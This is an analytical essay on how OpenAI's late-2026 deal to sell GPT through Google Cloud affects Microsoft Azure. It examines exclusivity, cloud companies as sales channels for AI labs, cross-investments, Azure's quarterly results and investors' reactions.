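Most companies whose main cloud is Azure have little reason to buy GPT from Google, because they can already use it on Azure, where their data is. Garman's argument about running models next to existing data applies as much to Microsoft as to Amazon.

Ganglani (2026) gives some practical support for this in *OpenAI Models on Google Cloud*, a blog post from the day of the announcement. Ganglani thought the main benefit was easier budgeting, which doesn't help a company with no commitment to Google.

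Ganglani, who tracks the prices of AI models, advised companies to assume, until Google published its prices, that they would pay the same as on Azure or directly from OpenAI. He told companies in regulated industries to wait for zero data retention. He also pointed out that moving to another cloud does not make a company less dependent on OpenAI, since it still uses the same models.

These were first-day judgments, and several could change if Google publishes low prices or finishes its security features. But a small discount would rarely justify moving from Azure, because a company would still have to set up its access rules again and test whether its applications run as quickly and reliably as before.

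However, this reply addresses only part of the argument, which is mostly about companies that might have become Azure customers because of GPT. The loyalty of existing customers has no bearing on those companies.

It also leaves out existing customers who may be quite easy to lose. Some companies presumably do most of their computing on Google Cloud and opened an Azure account only to get GPT. They have little data on Azure to move, and they may have unused commitments to Google. If they have not yet bought much else from Microsoft, they can let the Azure account lapse once Google's service is ready for production. Microsoft has not published how many such customers it has. If there are many, the October deal could hurt Azure even if every company that relies mainly on Azure stays.

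These reluctant Azure customers are also the best evidence that exclusivity once worked as its defenders suppose. Garman's waiting customers faced the same choice and made the opposite decision. Microsoft's loss depends on how many customers chose each way, and executives at Amazon and OpenAI have talked only about those who stayed away from Azure.

### Whether GPT was still special

Another reply is that exclusivity had lost much of its value before Microsoft gave it up. When GPT was clearly better than any other model a company could buy, a Google Cloud customer that refused to use Azure had to accept a worse model or go to OpenAI directly. Once Claude and Gemini were good enough for the same jobs, that customer could stay on Google Cloud and use one of them.

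Anthropic's 2025 revenue, almost half of which came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, is good evidence for this. Microsoft still had its exclusive right to sell GPT throughout that year, yet customers of the two rival clouds were spending heavily on another lab's frontier models. Azure was therefore far from the only cloud where a company could buy an advanced model, although the revenue figure does not show how many of those customers would have chosen GPT if their cloud provider had sold it.

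The Next Web took a similar view in April. It said cloud companies had earlier competed to offer the best models, but were now competing to make models useful in a company's existing work. On this view, exclusivity was already becoming less of an advantage. Google was competing in this newer way too, and had announced a $750 million fund to help its partners set up AI agents for customers.

The reply is hard to reconcile with Garman's account. If Claude and Gemini were perfect substitutes for GPT, AWS's customers would have had no reason to keep asking for OpenAI's models. They might have wanted GPT because their software was built around it, their employees knew ChatGPT, or it was better at particular tasks. Their continued demand suggests that many companies could manage with other models but did not consider them full substitutes.

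Exclusivity was therefore probably worth most just after OpenAI released a model that was clearly ahead in something customers cared about, and less as other labs caught up. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in April, about four months before GPT-6 Astra arrived. Under the old terms, a company that wanted to buy that model from a hyperscaler would have had to buy it through Azure. Instead, AWS was selling it to all its customers by 8 September.

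## The view that every large cloud will sell rival labs' models

Microsoft is no longer the only cloud company that sells a competitor's models alongside its own. Google now sells GPT as well as Gemini, and Amazon sells GPT and Claude, which come from rival labs. Most commentators on the October deal expected every large cloud to sell the best models, including rivals', and customers to choose a cloud for other reasons. If they are right, Azure has lost an advantage that no other cloud will gain, which is much less serious than losing it to Google.

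### Leone's argument

Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, made this case most clearly in comments to Fried. He said many Google Cloud customers want to use GPT without moving their data, and that offering it beside Gemini shows confidence. He did not think this necessarily hurt Gemini, because customers pay Google for its cloud platform, data services and security whichever model they use. Once every cloud has the top models, he expects customers to choose between clouds based on data, governance and costs.

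The point about data is easy to accept, since Garman said much the same about AWS's customers in April. The point about confidence is weaker, because Google had good reason to make the deal even if it was worried about Gemini. By October its customers could already get GPT from AWS or Azure, so leaving GPT out of Model Garden would not have stopped them from using it.

Whether Google earns enough from the rest of its services depends on the customer. Google has not published its cut of OpenAI's sales, but *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese account of a Reuters report from 29 September, puts the clouds' share at about 16 cents of every dollar they took for Anthropic's Claude in 2025.

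Suppose a retailer pays Google $5 million a year for databases and other services, plus $500,000 for Gemini. If it switches entirely to GPT and Google keeps 16%, Google's model revenue from the retailer falls to $80,000, but Google still receives the $5 million. Refusing to sell GPT would be a bad bet if it made the retailer even slightly more likely to leave. Now suppose a start-up spends $2 million on Gemini and $50,000 on everything else. If it switches to GPT, Google loses $1.68 million of the $2.05 million the start-up was paying. The example leaves out the cost of running the models and anything OpenAI pays Google for computers, but Leone's argument fits the retailer better than the start-up.

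*死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云*, an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI that 华尔街见闻 republished, suggested that as competition between the labs intensifies, companies will want to switch between models more often and a platform with all of them will become more useful.

Google's Flexible Savings Plans apply across model providers, as Pogorelec reported, so a company can presumably move half its work from GPT to Claude and keep its discount. Pogorelec described a customer-service assistant that uses a cheap model to sort messages and a more capable one to look into complaints. A company that buys both through Google has a reason to stay with Google but little reason to stay with either lab. Nadella, who calls models substitutable, wants the same for Microsoft's customers.

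### What Leone's argument implies for Azure

Leone did not mention Microsoft, so any conclusion about Azure is an inference. If companies use models in the cloud where they keep their data, Microsoft should keep most of its current Azure customers but will find it harder to win Google's. Cloud providers would then compete mainly for companies that are new to the cloud or are starting large projects.

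Azure has a mixed record on the three things Leone expects to matter. It already holds its customers' data. It may also have a temporary lead over Google in governance for GPT, because Google had not yet added zero data retention or Confidential Compute when it opened its preview.

Azure may have a large enough cost advantage over Google to offer more than a small discount on GPT. If Google keeps about 16 cents of each dollar of GPT it sells, it has little room to cut the price without OpenAI's agreement, whereas the April terms may let Microsoft keep most of the dollar. Microsoft could probably win a price war over GPT, but it has no reason to start one while Azure is short of computers.

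Fried added that OpenAI still has to persuade companies to choose its models over others on the same platform, which could make a cloud provider's existing relationships and infrastructure as important as its models. That would help all three clouds. Microsoft has sold software to large companies for decades, so it should do well in that kind of competition. It would do less well with young AI companies that have little data stored anywhere and care mainly about price and the supply of computers.

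### The clouds as sales channels

Looking at the deal from the labs' side, Hu thought the economics of building and running large models were pushing rivals to cooperate, and that the hyperscalers were the labs' main sales channels. As evidence, she cited the 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue that came through Amazon and Google.

That was about $2.16 billion of nearly $4.6 billion, according to 龙. The share had been 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. On those figures alone, the clouds looked likely to account for most of Anthropic's sales within a year.

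They had not done so by the middle of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the cloud share for the first half of the year as 48%. This newer figure covers Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), so Amazon and Google's combined share was at most 48% and probably lower.

Sales through the clouds still grew enormously in dollar terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the six months, which puts sales through the clouds at about $7.8 billion. But Anthropic's other sales grew about as fast, and more than half of its revenue still came from outside the three clouds. Hu's description of the clouds as "main" channels is therefore slightly too strong, even for the lab she used as her example.

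The percentages also depend on an accounting choice. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price a cloud customer pays as revenue and treats the cloud's cut as a selling cost. 龙 reported that the clouds' cut came to about $351 million in 2025. If Anthropic had counted only what it kept, the clouds' share of its revenue would have been about 43%.

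OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that its method follows established accounting rules because Anthropic is the main party to the sale. The cut in 2025 was far too small to support OpenAI's figure. But at the same 16% rate, the cut would have been about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI's complaint is plausible if it refers to a full year of sales at that level.

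Anthropic may also be a poor guide to OpenAI. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions directly to a very large number of people, without needing a cloud marketplace. Its business customers are more like Anthropic's, but OpenAI has published no comparable figure for them. The Anthropic numbers are good evidence that companies will buy a frontier model through their cloud provider, but not of how much of OpenAI's revenue will come that way.

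Selling through a cloud has risks for a lab. Anthropic told investors that the clouds give it a reach that would be hard for any one company to copy, but it also warned of conflicts of interest. The clouds can see its prices and contract terms, which could influence how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025.

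OpenAI is accepting similar risks with Google, whose models compete with GPT for customers. Competition regulators have paid attention to this mix of roles in Anthropic's case, according to 星島日報.

### Who invests in, supplies and sells whom

By late October 2026, each of the three clouds did business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Google also had a leading closed model of its own.

| Cloud company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic | Sells Gemini |
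|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Major shareholder; largest supplier of computing; sells GPT and has the right to launch it first | Promised to invest up to $5 billion; has at least $44.9 billion of computing orders; sells Claude | No sign of it |
| Amazon | Promised to invest $50 billion, partly with conditions; has $138 billion of computing contracts; sells GPT | Has invested $18 billion; has at least $110 billion of computing orders; sells Claude | No sign of it |
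| Google | No known stake; has rented computers to OpenAI since 2025; offers GPT in a private preview | Owned about 14% in June 2026 and promised up to $40 billion more; supplies computing; sells Claude | Yes |

Amazon perhaps has the most balanced position. *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* (Belkhit, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to AWS runs until April 2036, according to EconoTimes.

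Fortune (2026) estimated that Google's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $135 billion in June, about the same as the 2025 estimate for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Google agreed in April to invest another $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic is much smaller. As part of that deal, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the minimum commitment has since reached $44.9 billion.

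These stakes do not give the clouds control. Google cannot own more than 15% of Anthropic, and Amazon's limit is 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google does have some influence, because it can tie the later $30 billion to revenue targets. But revenue targets give a lab good reason to sell through as many clouds as possible, including Google's competitors.

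Computing contracts matter more to the cloud companies than their cut of model sales. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, Rijo reported. If that total covers the same contracts as the figures in the table, Google's share is about $114 billion and Microsoft's is a sixth of the total.

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reported that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. That is around seven times the estimated cut that cloud providers took from sales of its models, though some of the $9 billion probably went to other suppliers.

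Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment commentary by capefearadvisors, examined a set of OpenAI accounts with $34 billion of costs and found that close to half had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose money if some GPT customers moved to Google, but a great many would have to move before the loss matched what OpenAI pays for Azure.

### How neutral Google can be

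Hu said Google was presenting its cloud business as a neutral platform. Thomas Kurian had told Reuters in an earlier interview that Google Cloud was an open platform and welcomed any model popular with developers. Before the OpenAI deal, Google Cloud had also called its early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, part of a "commitment to offer our customers access to models from frontier AI labs".

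Google has done more than list many rival models. Two days after the OpenAI announcement, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced that customers could now choose a version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself. Google bills customers for this version, but Anthropic processes their data. Google would probably not let a competitor deal so directly with its customers if it wanted to push them towards its own model.

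Even so, Google has a financial reason to prefer selling Gemini to selling Claude, and Claude to GPT. It keeps all the money a customer spends on Gemini. When a customer chooses Claude, Google keeps a cut and owns part of Anthropic, which receives the rest. When a customer chooses GPT, Google keeps only a cut.

Microsoft probably prefers selling OpenAI's models to selling Anthropic's, because it owns much more of OpenAI and has better terms for selling its models. Customers may not notice such preferences as long as they can switch freely. The preferences could matter more when computers are scarce and a cloud has to decide whose model gets them, which is one of the risks Anthropic described to investors.

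### How analysts saw the 2025 compute deal

Reactions to the October deal were calmer than reactions to OpenAI's compute deal with Google a year earlier. When Reuters reported in 2025 that OpenAI would rent computers from Google, Wall Street still saw the two mainly as rivals in search. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all declined to comment.

Analysts at Scotiabank called the agreement "somewhat surprising", according to Oninvest's *OpenAI leases servers from Google*. They saw it as a major win for Google's cloud business but still worried that ChatGPT threatened Google's search engine. JPMorgan also found the partnership unexpected and thought it showed Google's strength in infrastructure.

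Morgan Stanley was more enthusiastic. It expected OpenAI's growing needs to speed up Google Cloud's growth, and asked whether Google would have rented computers to OpenAI if it feared that ChatGPT would hurt its search business. This argument is very close to Leone's about Gemini in 2026 and has the same weakness. OpenAI had other suppliers, so Google might have lost the revenue by turning it away without slowing ChatGPT down.

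Only one of these reactions dealt directly with Azure. In CRN's *Google Cloud's OpenAI Deal 'A Win For TPU Chips,' Microsoft Partner Says*, an unnamed executive at a company that sells Microsoft's services said the deal was "also a win for Google Cloud against Microsoft Azure". Although the executive said OpenAI had spent the year reducing its dependence on Microsoft, they still expected Microsoft to lead in AI.

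The executive also said that even Microsoft seemed unable to meet OpenAI's demand alone, which weakens the idea of a win against Azure. Microsoft had reported a shortage of computing capacity and said it would not object to OpenAI using other suppliers. If Azure had no spare machines, Google was taking work that Microsoft could not have done. But a company that buys GPT from Google might otherwise have bought it from Azure, so the idea of a win against Azure fits the 2026 deal better than the deal the executive was discussing.

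By October 2026 the surprise had gone. Leone and Hu wrote about customers, data and sales channels. Hu mentioned the rivalry in search, but neither treated it as a reason to doubt the deal. The banks' notes on the 2025 deal are useful mainly as history, because they covered OpenAI as a buyer of computing power and don't show the banks' views on Google selling OpenAI's models.

### Gemini and the gaps between the clouds

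Gemini is an exception to the view that every cloud will sell every leading model. There is no sign that Azure or AWS sells it, and Google's claim to be the only hyperscaler selling all three leading closed model families would be false if either did.

AWS does sell a Google model, Gemma 4, but it is open-weight, and its licence allows any company to offer it. AWS added it in September to its European Sovereign Cloud, which it keeps separate from its other data centres, according to 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*. Google had likewise sold OpenAI's open-weight models before October, including the small gpt-oss 20B, which Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* describes as suitable for ordinary computers. Google's claim therefore depends on the word "closed".

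Google has no rule against selling Gemini through another cloud company. Google Cloud's *Oracle to Offer Google's Gemini Models to Customers* (2025) announced in August 2025 that Oracle's cloud customers could use Gemini 2.5. In July 2026 Oracle (2026) said it would add Gemini models to its business applications. At the time of the first deal, TechRadar's *Oracle can now sell Gemini models following major Google Cloud deal* contrasted Oracle's willingness to sell many companies' models with the preferential alliances between Microsoft and OpenAI and between AWS and Anthropic. By October 2026 the larger clouds had moved much closer to Oracle's approach.

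Oracle is a smaller competitor, so Google risks less by selling through it. Letting Azure sell Gemini would bring Google new customers, but Gemini would no longer set Google's catalogue apart, and no other model does. Google is now in roughly the position Microsoft was in before April, except that Google owns the model and can keep it to itself without anyone's permission.

Gemini's value to Google in this way depends on how many companies insist on having it. If Gemini pulled clearly ahead of GPT and Claude, Leone's condition that every cloud has the top models would no longer hold, and Azure would be the cloud without a leading model. Google's claim accurately describes its contracts, but in October only invited customers could use all three model families on Google Cloud.

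Google also advertises more than 200 models, while Microsoft counts over 11,000 in Foundry. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, observed that providers like to show off how many models they have. The totals are a poor way to compare the two clouds, because a company choosing between GPT, Claude and Gemini gains very little from the thousands of others.

The same model can also be sold as different services, even on one cloud. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude. The one that Anthropic runs has all the features of Anthropic's own programming interface, according to Digital Matters, while the one that Google runs keeps the customer's data within Google's systems. A company may therefore have to choose between newer features and tighter control of its data even after it has chosen the model and the cloud.

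Release dates also differ among the three clouds, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, so companies that always want the newest model cannot yet treat the clouds as equivalent.

AWS's Gemma service is an example of how clouds can compete on governance. It processes every request in the German state of Brandenburg and by default keeps no copy of the data. A European hospital might choose it over a more capable model elsewhere, and Amazon would then have used a Google model to win a customer from Google. This supports Leone's view that governance will matter, but it contradicts him in one respect, because the clouds can compete this way long before they all have the same models.

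Exclusivity could also return in another form. In March, before Microsoft lost its sales rights, Belkhit argued that AWS had found a new kind of advantage in OpenAI Frontier, the platform for managing AI agents. He called the arrangement a blueprint and advised other clouds to seek similar ones with other labs. The Google deal covers OpenAI's models and Codex, so under the terms announced in February, a Google customer that wanted Frontier would still have to go to AWS or OpenAI.

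If companies come to care more about the software that manages their agents than about the models, the clouds will still differ even if they all sell the same models. Belkhit thought Microsoft was furthest behind, even though it was still the only cloud allowed to sell ordinary access to GPT.

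## What share prices and quarterly results show

If Microsoft lost something valuable when rival clouds began selling OpenAI's models, investors had reason to value its shares less, and Azure's sales should eventually suffer. Share prices react faster than sales, but they also respond to so many other things that their movements in the days around the Google deal are a poor test of whether Microsoft lost something valuable.

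### The market around 21 October

On Thursday 22 October 2026, the day after OpenAI and Google announced their deal, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.2%, its worst day since July, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell 2.6%. The Associated Press attributed the falls to "the latest shudder for AI stocks", which also pulled down markets abroad (*How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, ABC News, 2026).

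Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon are in both indexes, and a fall of 2% or 3% in any of them that day would have been ordinary. If Microsoft had fallen 3% while the Nasdaq fell 2.6%, the gap would not be evidence that the deal affected its shares, because large companies' shares often differ from the index by 0.4 percentage points on days when they have no news of their own.

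The deal also contained little news about Microsoft. Investors had known since 27 April that the company's rivals could sell OpenAI's products, and AWS had been doing so for almost six months, so a contract with Google was the obvious next step. Even if Microsoft's shares had not moved, that would not have shown that losing exclusivity was harmless, because investors could have priced in the damage in the spring.

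### The results of 28 October

Microsoft and Alphabet both reported their July to September results a week after the deal. Amazon was due to report a day later.

| | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.17 billion | $30.71 billion |
| Growth over a year | 48% | 103% |
| Implied revenue a year earlier | About $22.4 billion | About $15.1 billion |
| Implied increase | About $10.8 billion | About $15.6 billion |

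Azure's growth rate comes from Microsoft's release, *FY27 Q1*, and Google Cloud's comes from Alphabet's earnings report, as summarised in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Wheatley noted that Microsoft had never before given Azure's revenue in dollars. The two businesses are not quite alike, because Google Cloud's total has traditionally included the Workspace office programs, while Microsoft counts its office software separately from Azure.

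Azure grew faster than Microsoft had predicted. In July the company forecast growth of about 45% in constant currency, which excludes the effect of exchange-rate changes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Google Cloud had record growth and added far more revenue than Azure, despite starting from a smaller base. Its operating profit roughly tripled to $11.12 billion.

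Investors nevertheless sold Alphabet and bought Microsoft. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Advertising was a large part of the reason, as revenue from search and YouTube ads grew more slowly than some analysts had expected. Total revenue was $127.58 billion, slightly below forecasts. Earnings were $2.12 a share, against a forecast of around $3.01. Without investment losses of 55 cents a share, they would have been $2.67, still below the forecast.

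Alphabet's shares fell, but David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, an investment firm, told Huamani that the quarter "makes a real case" that the company could start taking the AI lead from Microsoft. He added that "the problem is everything else". He wanted search to grow faster, because investors fear that AI will take business from it. Wagner was discussing the results, not the OpenAI deal.

Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on data centres and equipment, also reached a record $51.4 billion, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was minus $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

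Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading. Herrera called Azure's growth a welcome sign for investors, who want evidence that Microsoft's spending on AI is paying off. Azure's revenue beat analysts' forecasts by about $850 million, and Microsoft's total revenue also beat forecasts. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that capital spending was $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion.

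Part of that saving is probably only delayed spending. *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the earnings call by the market-research company AlphaSense, reports that some computing capacity from outside suppliers was late and that Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate when the capacity arrives. Still, Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter, which makes its spending easier for investors to accept than Alphabet's.

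Few people trade after hours, so these first moves can shrink or reverse the next day. They also reflect only what investors learned that evening, and the Google deal had already been public for a week.

### Whether Azure's growth answers the critics

The quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks before OpenAI and Google announced their deal, so these sales figures cannot measure its effect. They are more useful for judging competition from AWS, which had offered OpenAI's models in some form since late April. However, GPT-6 Astra was on general sale there for only the last three weeks of the quarter.

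At first sight, growth of 48% seems inconsistent with the view that losing exclusivity hurt Azure. The figures for Foundry, Azure's counterpart to Bedrock and Model Garden, seem even more favourable. According to AlphaSense, Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year, and it had over 120,000 customers, up from the 100,000 Nadella reported in July.

But Microsoft attributed Foundry's growth to more efficient use of its AI chips, extra capacity for customers and higher revenue per token. The first two concern supply. Demand for Azure still exceeded what Microsoft could supply, so sales depended mostly on how many machines it had running.

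Azure could lose a good deal of business to AWS without any sign of it in its revenue, as long as more customers want to use it than it has room for. Suppose it has room for 100 customers and 120 want to use it. If ten of them go to AWS instead, Azure is still full. Its sales start to fall only when more than 20 have gone.

Microsoft was shortening the queue by adding 24 data centres during the quarter and cutting the time it takes to bring new Nvidia systems into service in its largest regions by about 20%. Azure would presumably have grown even faster if the outside suppliers had delivered on time.

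The 48% figure also compares the quarter with July to September 2025, so it includes growth from customers who joined Azure during the last seven months of exclusivity. Growth since the previous quarter is a better guide. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and the online office products, added nearly twice as much revenue from one quarter to the next as it had a year earlier. Microsoft's cloud business as a whole therefore kept growing after April.

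A loss of customers might show up first in new contracts, where Microsoft's figures were weaker. New commercial bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier, and the backlog was almost unchanged, at $677 billion at the end of September compared with $678 billion in June. Microsoft attributed the fall in bookings to the unusually large Azure commitments it had signed a year before. That explanation is reasonable, since a single contract with an AI lab can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. For the same reason, bookings are a poor way to detect whether ordinary companies are choosing AWS.

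On the same call, Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow by 49% to 50% in constant currency between October and December, the first forecast to cover the period after the Google deal. Its executives knew about the deal by then and evidently did not expect it to slow Azure noticeably. This is only mild evidence that the deal is harmless, because Google's service began as a restricted preview and Azure still had customers waiting.

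### How much of the growth was OpenAI's

OpenAI is one of Azure's largest customers, so its purchases could hide weakness in the rest of Azure's business. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in fiscal 2026, the year to June, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That averages about $6 billion a quarter, but in the September quarter the figure was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

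The Polish technology site CentrumXP explains that the $10 billion total covers OpenAI's purchases of Azure services and its revenue share payments. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) adds that the breakdown remains unclear. Since the money comes from OpenAI, the total presumably leaves out what Azure's other customers pay Microsoft for GPT. If a bank switches from Azure to Google for GPT, Microsoft loses that revenue, but the $10 billion does not fall.

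Microsoft has not published how much OpenAI paid in the September quarter of 2025, which is needed to separate OpenAI's purchases from the rest of Azure's growth. The annual total allows a rough estimate. If OpenAI paid the same amount in every quarter of fiscal 2026, it paid $6 billion in the September quarter. If its payments rose by equal steps to the latest quarter's $10 billion, it paid about $3.6 billion.

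| OpenAI's assumed payment a year earlier | OpenAI's part of Azure's $10.8 billion increase | Growth of the rest of Azure |
|---|---|---|
| $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | About 41% |
| $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion | About 23% |

A steady rise is much more likely than four equal payments followed by a sudden jump, so the second row is probably more accurate. By that estimate, OpenAI accounted for more than half of Azure's growth. The calculation counts everything OpenAI paid as Azure revenue. If Microsoft records some of the revenue share elsewhere, the rest of Azure grew somewhat faster than the table shows.

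Growth of 23% would still be healthy, and it is close to the 25% Hood gave in July for backlog growth without OpenAI. But it is much weaker evidence against Microsoft's critics than 48%. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from the published figures whether exclusivity would have brought in enough customers to raise 23% to 26%.

### The 70% estimate

Microsoft's AI business appears to depend on OpenAI even more than the company as a whole does. In August, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) presented that share as an enormous risk. TMTPost's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* gives the figures behind the estimate and states it more cautiously, as more than half and probably about 70%.

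The estimate compares the $24.1 billion from OpenAI with the $37 billion annual run rate of Microsoft's AI business, which is recent revenue projected over a year. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that Nadella announced this rate with the results for the March quarter. The $24.1 billion is 65% of the run rate. It would be 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue for the whole fiscal year if that revenue were about $34 billion, a little below the March rate. That is plausible because the business was smaller in the second half of 2025, although it had probably grown again by June.

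It is safer to say that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year. For its share to be under half, Microsoft would have needed over $48 billion of AI revenue, far more than the March rate implies. The main doubt is what Microsoft counts as AI. For example, OpenAI also pays for ordinary processors and a web search service, and some of that money may fall outside the $37 billion. TMTPost notes that Microsoft did not update its AI total in July, so there is no newer figure to check the estimate against.

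The same numbers give a rough upper limit on how much Microsoft could lose from wider sales of GPT. Subtracting OpenAI's $24.1 billion from $37 billion leaves about $13 billion a year for everything else in Microsoft's AI business, including Copilot subscriptions, Claude, computers rented to other AI companies, and sales of GPT to Azure's customers. Unless Microsoft's definition of AI leaves out much of what OpenAI pays for, those GPT sales were much smaller than OpenAI's payments in fiscal 2026. Foundry has grown very quickly since then, so the gap may have narrowed, but OpenAI's payments have also risen, to a rate of $40 billion a year.

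### What Microsoft gains and loses when OpenAI sells more

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which CentrumXP still puts at 27%, and any revenue share on Google's sales would offset part of what Azure loses. For example, if Google sold $1 billion of GPT and kept 16%, and OpenAI owed Microsoft 10% of the rest, Microsoft would receive $84 million. Microsoft's revenue would fall overall if more than about a twelfth of those sales came from customers who would otherwise have bought on Azure.

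That is a low threshold, and it may be too strict while Azure is short of computers. When a customer leaves, Microsoft can rent the machines to another waiting company and still collect any revenue share on what the departing customer buys from Google. Microsoft therefore loses little until supply catches up with demand. By then Google's service may be open to everyone, so the deal could start costing Microsoft money well after investors have stopped thinking about it.

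Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is harder to include in the calculation. If OpenAI becomes more valuable, Microsoft gains on paper, but it cannot use that gain to pay for data centres unless it sells shares or borrows against them. Even the paper gain depends largely on wider distribution bringing OpenAI new customers, not just moving existing ones between clouds.

### When OpenAI's revenue disappoints

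Investors reacted clearly to two reports about OpenAI's revenue, one shortly before the Google deal and one six weeks after it. According to *OpenAI-Bericht schockt KI-Szene* (Schlegel, 2026), shares in Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Arm and Intel fell on 8 October after a report that OpenAI had cut its revenue forecast to $50 billion. The Google deal came 13 days later, so it cannot have contributed to the fall.

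The second report, published by the Wall Street Journal late on 3 December, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook of more than $60 billion for the fourth quarter. The Journal linked the shortfall to a weak reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. By midday on 4 December, Microsoft's shares were down 3.1% at $452.54, while the Nasdaq was down about 2% (International Business Times, *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*, 2026).

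Microsoft's shares fell 3.1%, which took roughly $108 billion off its market value, based on the number of shares implied by its latest profit figures. CentrumXP values Microsoft's whole stake in OpenAI at $135 billion. Investors can hardly have decided in one morning that most of that stake was worthless, so they must also have been worried about something else.

Much of the fall reflected a decline in the wider market. If Microsoft's shares had fallen only as much as the Nasdaq, the company would have lost about $70 billion in market value. The remaining $38 billion or so is a better, though still crude, measure of the news's effect on Microsoft. It would be equivalent to writing off more than a quarter of the stake in OpenAI, or to a smaller write-off combined with lower expectations for Azure.

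According to International Business Times, slower growth at OpenAI could both reduce its demand for Azure and lower the value of Microsoft's shareholding. Shares in chipmakers and in companies that rent out computers for AI fell furthest that day, and Nvidia and Oracle had come under pressure alongside Microsoft in October. This suggests investors were worried about how much computing OpenAI and other AI companies will be able to buy. Concern about which cloud sells GPT would have given them little reason to sell shares in chipmakers, since all the clouds need chips.

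OpenAI's payments to Microsoft make this worry understandable. They come to $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year, which is about 80% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI also has to pay Amazon, Google, its staff and its other suppliers, so it must be relying heavily on money from investors. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for past sales, according to Prior. That is a large sum for one customer to owe, but it was no more than an average quarter's bill, so it is not in itself a sign of late payment.

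OpenAI's finances may matter more to Microsoft's investors than the Google deal does. If OpenAI cut its payments to Microsoft by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $1 billion of revenue a quarter. The deal would do the same damage only if Azure's customers moved $4 billion a year of GPT spending to Google and no other customers were waiting to replace them. Microsoft's entire AI business apart from OpenAI was bringing in only about $13 billion a year in the spring.

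However, the share price reactions make an uneven comparison, because both reports about OpenAI's revenue contained new and unwelcome figures, while the Google deal came with no sales figures. Investors may pay more attention to where OpenAI's models are sold if Microsoft reports that Azure customers are leaving.

The two concerns also overlap, because selling through more clouds is one way OpenAI can raise the money it owes Microsoft. An investor worried about OpenAI's bills therefore has some reason to welcome the Google deal. So far there is little sign that wider distribution has helped. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, even though AWS was selling GPT-6 Astra to any customer throughout. Sales through AWS may have been small, replaced sales elsewhere, or made up for losses in another part of OpenAI's business. Google probably contributed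 almost nothing, since its customers were still testing the models in a preview for at least most of that time.
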